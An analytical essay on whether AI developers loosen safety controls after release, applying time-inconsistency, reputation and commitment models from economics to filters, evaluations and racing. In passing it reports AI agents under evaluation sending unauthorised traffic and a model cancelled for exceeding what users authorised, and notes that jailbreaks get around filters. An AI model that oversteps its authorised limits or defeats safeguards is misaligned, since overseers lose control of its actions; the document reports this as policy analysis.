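# Do AI safety controls loosen after release? Slow safeguards, fast deployment decisions and the commitment problem

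## What the safety controls are and how fast each can change

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose models and sell access to them, mostly through online services. The most capable models can help with dangerous work, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons, so developers put safety controls around them. A safety control is anything a developer uses to limit harm from a model. The most important ones here are evaluations, which test a model; filters, which check its inputs and outputs; and access rules, which set who may use it and for what.

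Good controls take weeks or years to build, while a company can decide to release a finished model in days. This difference in speed raises the worry that once a developer has decided on a release, or made one, it may loosen the controls that stand in the way. Loosening a control means changing it so that it lets through more of what it exists to stop or applies in fewer situations. Whether and why this happens are empirical questions, and answering them requires first knowing what each control does and how quickly a developer can change it.

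### From trained model to public release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages through which a new model reaches the public. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, computing environments that limit what the model can reach. In the second stage, which OpenAI calls internal deployment, employees start using the model for practical work. The last stage is external deployment, which is what people usually mean by release. The model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

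Reviews draw much of their evidence from evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Developers run them before and after release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a recent example. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, received access to OpenAI's model on October 26, 2026. One of its tests asked the model for help getting dangerous orders past the screening that DNA suppliers use. With OpenAI's biology filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio shared its first findings on October 30, received an updated version on November 6 that refused every request, and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

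The filters in that story are separate from the model. A filter is a classifier, usually a smaller model, that reads requests or answers and blocks or reroutes the ones it flags. In one kind of rerouting, called a fallback, an older and less capable model answers instead. Some refusals come from the model's training and others from the filter, so SecureBio could test the same model with the filters on and off. A false positive is a harmless request that a filter flags, such as a student's question about how vaccines work.

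An access rule limits who may use a model, or for what purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, describes several in use. Developers may release a model to a limited group first, check who their customers are, and close accounts they find being used for crime. SecureBio points out that a developer may also turn off its biology filters for trusted users, so that preventing misuse by those users depends more on vetting and the model's own refusals.

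A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which capabilities require which of these controls. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger controls are required. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. The company commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that covers the company's legal duties in California and the EU, uses numbered tiers. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons when it can meaningfully help a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, create a known threat.

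Companies now sell models that cross such thresholds. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's determination that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Under its framework, OpenAI could release this model but had committed to strong enough controls, so a great deal depends on whether those controls stay as they were at release.

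### What makes controls slow and releases fast

Evaluations are slow because a test that works on one model often needs rebuilding for the next. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers have to design or adapt methods, build the software that lets a model use tools, debug it all, and re-run the tests that failed. With three weeks or less, they usually lack the time for this and often find only the obvious weaknesses. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one week, while SecureBio had 15 weekdays from first access to final report. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge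 that a longer window may delay the release, and that the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the testers end up examining a rather different model from the one the public gets.

A filter is slow to build but quick to adjust. To build or retrain one, a developer has to collect examples of harmful and harmless requests, train a classifier on them, attack it to find ways around it, and check how much ordinary traffic it blocks. The classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer picks the score above which requests are blocked. Moving that cutoff only requires changing a setting, which a developer can do in hours.

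Moving the cutoff only trades one kind of error for another. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a filter sees a million requests, a hundred of them harmful. It catches 95 of the harmful requests but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. If users complain, the developer can raise the cutoff that afternoon and halve the false positives to 5,000, but the filter may then catch only 85 of the harmful requests. With the same classifier, a higher cutoff can never catch more harmful requests and will normally catch fewer. To cut false positives without letting more harm through, the developer needs a better classifier, which means returning to the slow route. A company under pressure to fix an overcautious filter quickly will therefore tend to loosen it first.

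Vetting users is slow because someone has to check who each applicant is and what they want the model for. Shutting an account or dropping the vetting requirement takes only a moment.

Amending a safety framework takes drafting, review and approval. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also the safety document that a California law requires and the public summary of the one that the EU code calls for, so the company has reason to be careful with the wording. But Bengio and colleagues describe such frameworks as mostly voluntary, and a company can change a rule it set for itself as soon as its leaders agree.

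A release decision can be much faster, because the model, servers and customers are already in place and only a few people have to approve it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. SecureBio's final report on GPT-6.2 Astra was ready on a Friday, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. OpenAI had known the main finding for two weeks by then, so the dates alone are no evidence of haste. Competition adds pressure to release quickly. Bengio and colleagues observe that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals.

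Still, a developer can stop a release or pause training. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of Astra 6.1 after internal tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model fell short on staying within the limits of what users had authorised, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a phase of training that rewards a model for good results, while staff strengthened the research environments and extended monitoring. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

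Developers can make most of these adjustments only while the model stays on their servers. If they publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can run a copy without the filters, and the developers can't change the settings on those copies later.

### When releases come faster than reviews

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the timing problem as an inequality, which they call control lag. Applied to releases, and in slightly simpler notation, it reads:

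*I* < *A* + *R*

*I* is the typical interval between consequential releases, *A* is the time it takes to assess one, and *R* is the time it takes to put an adequate response in place.

The effect of the inequality depends on how the developer organises its reviews. Suppose a company releases a model every six weeks, needs ten weeks to assess and respond to each one, and doesn't wait for that work to finish before the next release. If one team handles the models in turn, it finishes with the first model ten weeks after release, when a successor is already four weeks old. It finishes with the second model 14 weeks after release and the fifth 26 weeks after, and the delay keeps growing. If the company can hire enough people to review several models side by side, the delay stays at ten weeks for each, which is still longer than the interval between releases.

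*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls this backlog "review debt". A developer accumulates it by training or deploying a new generation of models before properly assessing the important uncertainties and incidents from the last one. The paper proposes that every developer publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. It also reports a delay at OpenAI. In May 2026, engineers there noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents under internal evaluation, but they understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The case shows that about two months can pass between noticing a warning sign and understanding it, even for people with full access. These agents were still in testing, so the case is not direct evidence about released models.

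None of this proves that controls are inadequate, according to Sienicki and Sienicki, because existing restrictions may already cover whatever is new in a model, and a developer can postpone deployment until its response is ready. GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates the first reason. The early version's own refusals had largely failed on the DNA-screening test, but every version with the full production filters refused every request. The filters made up for the weak refusals during the week OpenAI took to supply a fix, which was before release. SecureBio is not much reassured, since people can get around filters with jailbreaks, prompts built to defeat safeguards.

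A developer can change the inequality by postponing releases. If each release has to wait until the developer has assessed the last one and responded, *I* becomes at least as long as *A* + *R*. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on the schedule the developer chooses. A favourable ratio does not show that a model is safe, however. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer their two durations only as a warning indicator, because the length of a review does not show how good it is.

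### Late, weakened, reinterpreted or corrected

When critics say that a company has dropped its safeguards, they may mean any of four different events. Suppose a safety framework requires a biology filter on every model above a certain threshold, and a model on public sale answers a pathogen question that critics think the filter should have blocked.

Perhaps the filter wasn't ready, in which case the control was late but not loosened. Settling this requires the dates when the developer had grounds to think the model was over the threshold, when it released the model, and when the filter went live. A developer that knowingly releases a model before the required filter exists has still broken its own rule.

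The developer may also have weakened an existing filter, for instance by raising the cutoff. The evidence would be a drop in the share of harmful requests the filter catches, measured on the same test requests before and after the change. There can be a good reason to weaken a filter, such as new evidence that the danger is smaller than people feared. If nothing new has come to light and the developer just finds its promise less attractive now that it has to keep it, economists call this time inconsistency.

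Third, the developer can reinterpret the rule so that it doesn't apply, without changing the filter or the rule's wording. It might judge that the model falls just short of the threshold, or that a limited preview doesn't count as a release. This is the hardest of the four to detect, because frameworks deliberately leave room for judgment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bases the decision that a model has reached a threshold on a "holistic judgment" of all the available evidence. This is reasonable because test scores are only proxies for danger, and the same document says that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it merely couldn't rule this out. But a developer could also use this discretion to be less cautious. To tell the difference, an outsider would want to see criteria that the developer wrote down before the results came in, and to compare the decision with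 the one it made on an earlier model with similar scores. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend something similar, based on medical trials, where researchers register in advance what will count as success.

Finally, the filter may have been blocking harmless questions, including this one, and the developer may have corrected it. A correction lowers the false positive rate without changing the catch rate, so confirming one requires measuring both. SecureBio uses a suitable test, BioTIER, which checks both that a model refuses hazardous biology questions and that it answers benign ones. User complaints about false positives show that the filter needed correcting, but not that the developer changed nothing else.

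In practice, a single change can both correct a safeguard and weaken it. The developer in the invented example stopped blocking 5,000 harmless requests but let ten additional harmful ones through. Whether that was a good trade depends on how harmful those ten requests were. The same question applies to the changes Anthropic made after release to the filters on its model Claude Fable 5.

Some of this evidence is public. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, comes with a change log. Dated records like this help identify controls added late and interpretations that changed. Catch rates are harder to find because, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards. If a filter blocks less than it did last month, an outsider without the catch rate can't tell whether it was corrected or weakened.

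## Models of why a developer breaks a promise it meant to keep

A developer might loosen a filter after release because it never intended to keep it strict, which would be ordinary deceit. Economists have been more interested in the puzzle of time inconsistency, in which someone makes a promise sincerely, learns nothing new, and still does best by breaking it when the time comes. The standard account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The background paper for their shared Nobel Prize in economics (2004) calls time inconsistency the article's key insight.

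Their simplest example is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. People would build elsewhere if they believed this, but they know the government will want to protect the houses once they are standing. So they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Patents raise the same difficulty, because a government wants to promise an inventor a monopoly before the invention exists, but once it does, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it.

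Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that the policymaker will keep choosing this way. A consistent policy is usually worse than the best plan because people act first, partly on their expectations of what the policymaker will do later. Once they have acted, the policymaker no longer has any reason to consider how its choice influenced them, whereas the best plan takes that influence into account. The two coincide only if expectations have no effect on what people do, or if what people do makes no difference to the policymaker's goal. Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for the problem to arise, and the policymaker in their model wants what society wants and knows exactly what its actions will do.

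Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, had already found a version that involves only one person. Suppose a manager gives full weight to the current month and half weight to every later month. In January she plans a filter that will cost 4 in March and prevent losses of 6 in April. In January she counts these as 2 and 3, so the plan is worthwhile. In March she counts the cost as 4 and the benefit still as 3, so she drops the filter. Strotz proved that a person who keeps reconsidering will stick to the original plan only if she discounts the future at a constant rate, which keeps the relative weight of March and April the same in January as in March.

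### A strict filter as a promise

A developer can face the Kydland and Prescott problem when it promises a strict filter to win trust. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that customers and governments will allow a model into wide use if they trust the developer to keep a strict filter on dangerous biology questions. A trusted release earns 10 per period. The strict filter costs the developer 4, mostly in business lost to false positives. A loose filter costs it 2, its own share of the resulting harm. If outsiders expect it to loosen the filter, they keep access restricted, and the developer earns 3 after costs.

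| What outsiders expect | What the developer does | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | Keeps it strict | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Strict filter | Loosens it | 10 − 2 = 8, once |
| Loose filter | Loosens it | 3 |

Before release, the developer compares 6 with 3 and sincerely wants to keep the filter strict. After release, it already has the outsiders' trust, so it compares 6 with 8 and prefers to loosen the filter. Outsiders who know these payoffs can predict this, so they restrict access from the start and the developer gets 3. Nobody has changed their mind about the danger. The developer would be better off if it were unable to loosen the filter, because it would then get 6 instead of 3.

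A penalty for loosening would solve this. With a penalty of *P*, breaking the promise yields 8 − *P*, which is less than the 6 from keeping it whenever *P* is above 2. The developer then keeps the filter strict, outsiders trust it, and the developer gains 3 per period without ever incurring the penalty.

The analogy with governments is imperfect in two ways. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker pursues the public good, whereas a developer counts only the harm that comes back to it, so the total harm from a breach may be far larger than anything in the table. The argument also holds only if outsiders withhold something valuable when they expect a breach. If customers would buy the model anyway, the developer gains nothing from the promise and has no reason to want to be bound by it. In that case the problem is just that other people bear the harm, and someone else would have to impose a remedy.

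### When reputation is enough

A developer releases many models, so it may keep its promise now to be trusted later. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out how far this concern for reputation can replace a formal penalty. Their policymaker is a central bank that can briefly boost the economy by creating more inflation than people expect. They compare the bank's immediate gain from cheating (the "temptation") with the present value of what it loses once people stop believing it (the "enforcement").

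In the filter example the temptation is 8 − 6 = 2. The loss is 6 − 3 = 3 in every later period, if outsiders never trust the developer again. How much this loss matters now depends on the discount factor, *δ*, which is the value today of 1 to be received next period. Keeping the promise is worth 6 in every period, or 6/(1 − *δ*) in total. Breaking it is worth 8 now and 3 in every period after that, or 8 + 3*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping it is at least as good when

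6 ≥ 8(1 − *δ*) + 3*δ*,

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 0.4.

Outsiders might forgive sooner. In Barro and Gordon's main model, people distrust the bank for only one period. The developer would then lose 3 only once, so it would keep its promise only if 3*δ* were at least 2, which raises the threshold for *δ* to 2/3. Permanent distrust is better in the simple model, where nobody ever has to carry out the punishment. But Barro and Gordon point out that this changes if people can't tell cheating from bad luck. A dangerous answer may come from a filter the developer loosened or from a jailbreak. If outsiders sometimes blame the wrong cause, permanent distrust will ruin some honest developers, so a shorter punishment may be better.

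Both thresholds are low. If a period is three months, even a fairly impatient company has a discount factor well above 0.9, so concern for its reputation should easily be enough to make it keep its promises. If developers do break such promises, something in the example must be wrong.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that outsiders notice when a filter is loosened. If they discover it with probability *q* in each period, the condition becomes *δ* ≥ 2/(2 + 3*q*). The threshold is 0.4, as before, if discovery is certain, but it rises to 0.87 if the chance is one in ten and 0.985 if it is one in a hundred. If each period is a quarter, a company that discounts money at 10% a year has a *δ* of about 0.976, so it would break its promise in the last case. Schelling (1956) made the general point in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a person can stake their reputation on a promise only if others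 can observe both the promise and the outcome.

Outsiders see little of what AI developers do. *Silent Revision* (2026) is about changes to safety frameworks that companies did not disclose. Even a public threshold is of limited use if nobody can audit it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) observes that a company can then choose how fast to deploy and still claim to meet commitments like its competitors'. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), companies define safety, test themselves against their own definitions and interpret the results, and no outside body can impose consequences under voluntary commitments. It also notes that several companies have nonetheless delayed or restricted deployments after their own evaluations. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without external enforcement.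 This is too strong as a general claim, since the example shows that reputation can be enough to make a company keep its promise when breaches are visible and the company expects to stay in business for some time. The claim is much more plausible for filters whose catch rates nobody outside the company knows.

The temptation also varies between releases. If loosening the filter on one valuable release gained the developer 27 instead of 2, permanent distrust would deter it only if *δ* were at least 0.9. Barro and Gordon expect the temptation to be strong during wars, when governments badly need the revenue that surprise inflation brings. A developer under pressure from a rival may be in a similar position. It may also doubt that it will still be competing next year, which lowers its effective discount factor. Barro and Gordon also warn that their mechanism fails if everyone knows when the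 game will end. A developer that regarded one model as the last that mattered would have no later trust to protect. Outsiders who knew this would not trust its promises about that model, so it would have less to lose by breaking its promise about the one before.

Weak reputation need not mean that every promise is worthless. In Barro and Gordon's model the bank's cost in each period is

(*a*/2)*π*² − *b*(*π* − *π*ᵉ),

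where *π* is inflation, *π*ᵉ is the inflation people expected, *a* measures how costly inflation is and *b* how valuable surprises are. Without any commitment the bank chooses *π* = *b*/*a*. The ideal rule is zero inflation, but one period of lost trust isn't enough to enforce it. The best rule that can be enforced is

*π* = (*b*/*a*)(1 − *δ*)/(1 + *δ*).

With a discount factor of 0.8, this is one ninth of the inflation the bank would choose without commitment. If filters also vary in strictness, a developer may be able to make a believable promise to use a fairly strict filter, but not the strictest one. A safety framework with looser requirements could then protect the public better than a stricter one.

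### Handing the decision to someone stricter

A developer can give the decision to somebody with different priorities instead of relying on its own future self. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that a society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. People know the banker's priorities, so they expect less inflation. But the banker also responds badly to large economic shocks and lets employment fluctuate too much. The ideal banker in Rogoff's model therefore puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

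In the filter example, the company loosens the filter because keeping it strict means a loss of 4, while loosening it means a loss of 2 from harm. A head of safety who gave the harm triple weight would compare 4 with 6 and keep the filter strict. Now suppose that legitimate researchers flood the service with questions during a disease outbreak, raising the loss from the strict filter to 9 for a few weeks. The company should then loosen the filter if outsiders would accept a temporary change. The head of safety would agree, because 9 exceeds 6, but a colleague who gave the harm five times its weight would compare 9 with 10 and refuse. A moderate weight leads to the right decision in both cases, but only because the filter has just two settings. Where policy can vary by degrees, as in Rogoff's model, extra strictness always sacrifices some flexibility.

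Economists have disagreed about whether curbing excess inflation has to make employment less stable. Svensson argued in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* that society can keep a banker with ordinary priorities and set a lower inflation target. This removes the excess inflation without making employment less stable, as long as unemployment in one period doesn't carry over into the next. Herrendorf and Lockwood replied in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* that a banker who is stricter about inflation can still be worth having when the temptation to inflate varies unpredictably and the government can't write instructions for every situation. AI developers seem closer to this second case. A company could tell its safety team to let through no more than 5% of harmful requests, but it can't list in advance all the kinds of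 misuse that a new model will make possible, or know how much money it could make by relaxing that limit.

Delegation also fails if the company can overrule the delegate. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, can only make recommendations to the company's leadership. A strict adviser may make loosening safeguards more embarrassing, but the leaders who are tempted to do it still make the final choice. To be a delegate in Rogoff's sense, the head of safety would need the power to refuse and protection against dismissal for using it.

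### Making the promise costly to break

Schelling's essay is about the advantages of being unable to change one's mind. He notes that companies have a legal "right" to be sued. Nobody would lend to a company they couldn't sue, so, in his words, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise." The penalty above 2 in the filter example likewise lets the developer make a promise that others can believe.

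A penalty is less likely to hold a developer to its promise if whoever can waive it gains from doing so. Schelling imagines a house buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The bet makes his limit more believable, until the seller finds the third party and pays a small sum to have it cancelled. A developer that promises its business customers a strict filter has a similar problem. The customers suffer from the false positives too, so many of them will happily agree if the developer offers to loosen the filter. The promise would be safer if the power to waive the penalty belonged to someone who bears the harm from a looser filter and has no share in the savings, such as a public authority.

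Vague wording also weakens a commitment. Schelling advises leaving as little room as possible to judge whether the time to act has come, since by then everyone involved may prefer to decide that it hasn't. He accepts that this can require arbitrary limits and stand-ins for what matters. A promise to block 95% of the requests in a fixed test set would be cruder than a promise to manage biological risk responsibly, but people could see when the developer had broken it. He also recommends dividing a large promise into small ones. If governments widened access to a model in ten steps, each depending on the developer having kept its promise at the last, a developer that cheated at any one step would stand to gain only a tenth of the business and to lose all the later steps.

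*Ulysses Revisited* (Elster, 2000) gives a more general list of ways people can protect themselves against passion, changed preferences or time inconsistency. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or avoid learning that it exists. Delay suits filters well because a developer can otherwise move a cutoff in hours. If the developer had to announce any loosening sixty days ahead, and outsiders could restrict access during that time, it could not get the payoff of 8 in the table. It would be choosing between 6 and 3, as it was before release. Kydland and Prescott proposed a longer delay for governments. Congress would legislate the rules of economic policy, and each new rule would take effect only after two years.

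*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how hardware could remove a developer's option to break its promise. The owner of an AI chip would commit it to a set of rules for a fixed time and be unable to revoke them, and the chip could prove to others that the commitment existed. Owners could also agree to renew well before the term ran out, so that a failure to renew would serve as a warning. This is a proposal for hardware, and somebody would still have to translate "keep the filter strict" into rules that a chip can check.

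A company is not a single person, which complicates the comparison with Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. *Ulysses Unbound*, another chapter of Elster's book, discusses the idea that a society binds itself through its constitution, and quotes Spinoza on the kings of Persia, who could not repeal their own established laws. *Ulysses Rebound*, a York University thesis, identifies two common objections: that such commitments don't really bind, and that they bind other people. The thesis argues that both objections misunderstand commitment, but they point to practical difficulties for a developer. A board that adopts a safety rule can usually repeal it, and if it manages to make the rule permanent, it binds successors who never agreed to it and may know more.

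All these devices cause problems when circumstances change. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as a course of action that an actor has made impossible to abandon, or to abandon without loss, and warns that this can leave people without recourse when the stakes are high. In the outbreak example, sixty days' notice would make the researchers wait almost two months. Kydland and Prescott would allow exceptions for emergencies, and Schelling would reply that an emergency clause is a loophole. The disagreement is easier to manage if someone other than the developer declares the emergency.

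### Speed limits that adapt

A promise would need less protection if its terms changed with the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) formally model such an arrangement in *Technology Speed Limits*. A company decides how far to scale up a technology, and nobody is sure whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. The company and a regulator can learn by deploying more of it or by waiting, since some effects take time to appear. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is more willing to gamble than society is, because it captures more than its share of large gains or bears less than its share of the harm.

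An adaptive speed limit is a cap on how far the company may scale up by each date. The penalty is zero up to the cap and infinite above it. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts the cap as new information arrives.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in each of two periods a developer can release a model to nobody (level 0), a small pilot group (level 1) or everyone (level 10). There is a 60% chance that the model is beneficial, in which case society gains 1 per level in each period. Otherwise society loses 2 per level. Releasing the model to everyone from the start has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 in each period, or −4 in total. Now suppose that a pilot would show by the second period whether the model is harmful, and that the developer can expand a release but can't take it back. Society loses 0.2 on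 average during the pilot. In the second period, the model goes to everyone if it is beneficial and stays with the pilot group if it isn't, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2. The total is 5, so the regulator caps the first period at level 1. If laboratory testing could provide the same information without a pilot, the regulator would start at level 0 and the total would be 6.

Without a cap, a developer that bore only a quarter of the harm would release to everyone at once. It would value an immediate full release at 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 in each period, or 8 in total, and starting with the pilot at 6.2.

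Koh and Sanguanmoo's Theorem 1 establishes that no scheme of taxes or limits gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the adaptive speed limit. The worst case is taken across everything the company might privately learn and all the risk preferences the model allows. Because the company might know nothing extra, the regulator can't guarantee a better result than it would get by steering the technology itself. The harder part of the proof concerns a company that goes slower than the cap. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, any bad news that makes it hold back would also justify society holding back. In the example, a developer that privately knew the model was harmful would skip the pilot, and society would avoid the loss.

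Theorem 2 deals with the regulator's own promises. If there are finitely many levels of technology, the adaptive speed limit is the only scheme that gives this guarantee and is also time-consistent. Time-consistent means that the regulator could never switch to another scheme that would do at least as well for every kind of company and better for some. In the example, the regulator sticks to the plan because it already provides for what the regulator will want, which is to raise the cap to 10 after good news and leave it at 1 after bad news. A scheme that paid the company to reach the cap could give the same guarantee at the outset, but the regulator would later do better by changing the payments so that a company with bad news had more reason to stop short.

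These results depend on assumptions that fit AI unevenly. In the model, scaling up is irreversible. That is true of published weights, but a developer can withdraw a system that runs on its own servers, which makes early deployment less dangerous than in the model. The cap also has to be enforceable, so someone must be able to measure how far a company has scaled up and stop it. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't settle where the limits should be, who should set them or how anyone would monitor them. Irrevocable rules built into chips might be part of the answer. The regulator also discounts the future at a constant rate, which rules out the inconsistency that Strotz described, but elected governments may not discount that way.

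Theorem 2 is about a regulator who wants what society wants, so it does not imply that a company will obey a cap it set for itself. This is the theorem's biggest gap when applied to a developer's own promises. A company that starts with a limited release and promises to expand only after good results has made a promise with the same form as an adaptive speed limit, but it still has the gambler's preferences that made the limit necessary.

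### New information or a broken promise

Loosening a filter after good news can be part of a developer's original plan, just as raising the cap after good news is part of the plan under an adaptive speed limit. Loosening a filter therefore does not prove time inconsistency. Under Strotz's definition, a person is time-inconsistent only if they depart from the plan even though everything has turned out as expected. Kydland and Prescott allow for uncertainty by letting a plan specify different actions for different observations. If a developer promises a strict filter and then finds that the model can't help anyone make a pathogen, removing the filter may be what the best plan would have prescribed.

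A useful check is whether the people who made the promise would have approved the change if they had known what the developer knows now. They probably wouldn't have promised the filter if tests before release had shown that it caught almost nothing the model didn't already refuse. But they would have objected to a change made only because false positives annoy customers, if they had expected that annoyance when they made the promise.

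The question needs careful wording because the developer now knows that outsiders trust it. If the original decision-maker were told this, she might approve the loosening for the same bad reason as everyone else, which is that it yields 8 instead of 6. The better question is whether she would have written the exception into the promise, where outsiders could read it before deciding whether to trust her. She would never have written "we will loosen the filter once you have given us access", because that would have left her with 3. But she might well have written "we will loosen it if independent tests find no increase in harmful answers", and outsiders might have accepted that.

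Pressure from competitors is harder to classify. A rival's release is news in that nobody knew its date. But a developer that promises to hold firm under competition has already taken rivals into account, and a rival's release is the kind of situation the promise was meant to cover. The classification may be different if the promise was openly conditional on what other companies did.

Outsiders can apply the check only if they have records of what the developer believed when it made the promise and of when it learned what changed its mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends change logs that give reasons, which would help outsiders distinguish learning from strategic adaptation and from a weakening of commitments. It cites Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause unilaterally as a change that the company explained publicly at length. Published reasons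 make the check possible, but a company that wants to loosen a control will look harder for evidence in favour of loosening it. The reasons are more credible if the evidence came before the pressure to loosen the control, or if the company had said in advance what evidence would change its mind.

If the original decision-makers would have refused the change, the developer can't defend it as learning, but time inconsistency isn't the only other explanation. New leaders may care less about the risk than their predecessors, which Elster would count as a change of preference. Or the promise may have been insincere, in which case the developer never changed its plan. Internal documents could distinguish these explanations by showing whether the people who made the promise budgeted for keeping it and whether the same people later decided to break it.

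## Models of rivals whose capabilities outrun safety work

Time inconsistency can arise without competitors, but competition gives a developer another reason to put speed ahead of safety. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies said they favoured slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

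### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the model, two firms each choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that races for three years gains three units. The frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g*. Since *g* is below 1, the capability of a firm that keeps racing must eventually exceed the threshold.

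A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any time, but only while the frontier is above the threshold. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes, stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further ahead. A hazard of 0.05 per year means roughly a 5% chance of disaster in a year. Firms that pause above the threshold remain exposed until safety catches up.

A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Because *α* is larger than *β*, equal progress raises both firms' profits. Development costs nothing, so the only reason to hold back is fear of disaster.

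Fudenberg and Koh focus on two plans. Under the racing profile, both firms develop at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing profile, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then follow it at speed *g*. If they are already above it, they pause until it reaches them, or race if it is so far behind that waiting would be worse than racing. When one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up. The leader plays its best response, which may be to slow down at once, race a bit further before pausing, or race forever.

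### When pacing pays

The arithmetic is simplest if the hazard is flat, meaning that it jumps to a constant *λ* as soon as the frontier passes the threshold. Suppose two level firms start exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at rate *α* − *β* but they face the hazard *λ*. If both pace, profits grow only at *g*(*α* − *β*) but there is no hazard. With a discount rate *r*, and counting in multiples of current annual profit, the payoffs are

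racing: 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

Pacing pays at least as much when *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), where the right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down.

This example uses *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2, with time in years. Profits grow at a rate of 0.1 a year under racing and 0.05 under pacing, so pacing is better for both firms once the hazard is above 0.05. The discount rate doesn't affect this cutoff, but it does affect the payoffs. At a discount rate of 0.2, pacing is worth 6.67 years of current profit.

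| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Profiles that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6.67 | 8.33 | Racing only |
| 0.10 | 6.67 | 5.00 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 6.67 | 3.33 | Pacing only |

In the first row, firms race because disaster is unlikely, but a hazard of 0.02 still gives a 33% chance of disaster over 20 years. Society might well want them to pace at that risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they counted everyone else's losses.

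The firms' starting point also matters. Suppose the hazard is 0.10 and both firms are already above the threshold. If they pause, they remain exposed to the hazard and their profits stop growing, so with these numbers waiting is worthwhile only if safety will catch up within about 2.3 years. If catching up will take longer, even firms following the pacing profile will race. Firms that put off slowing down for too long can therefore lose their reason to do it.

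### Whether either firm would deviate

A plan can leave both firms better off and still collapse because each gains by cheating, as often happens in price-fixing cartels. The last column of the table concerns a stricter test, whether the plan is an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither firm can do better by changing its own plan while the other keeps to its own. The equilibria here are Markov perfect, meaning that a firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold.

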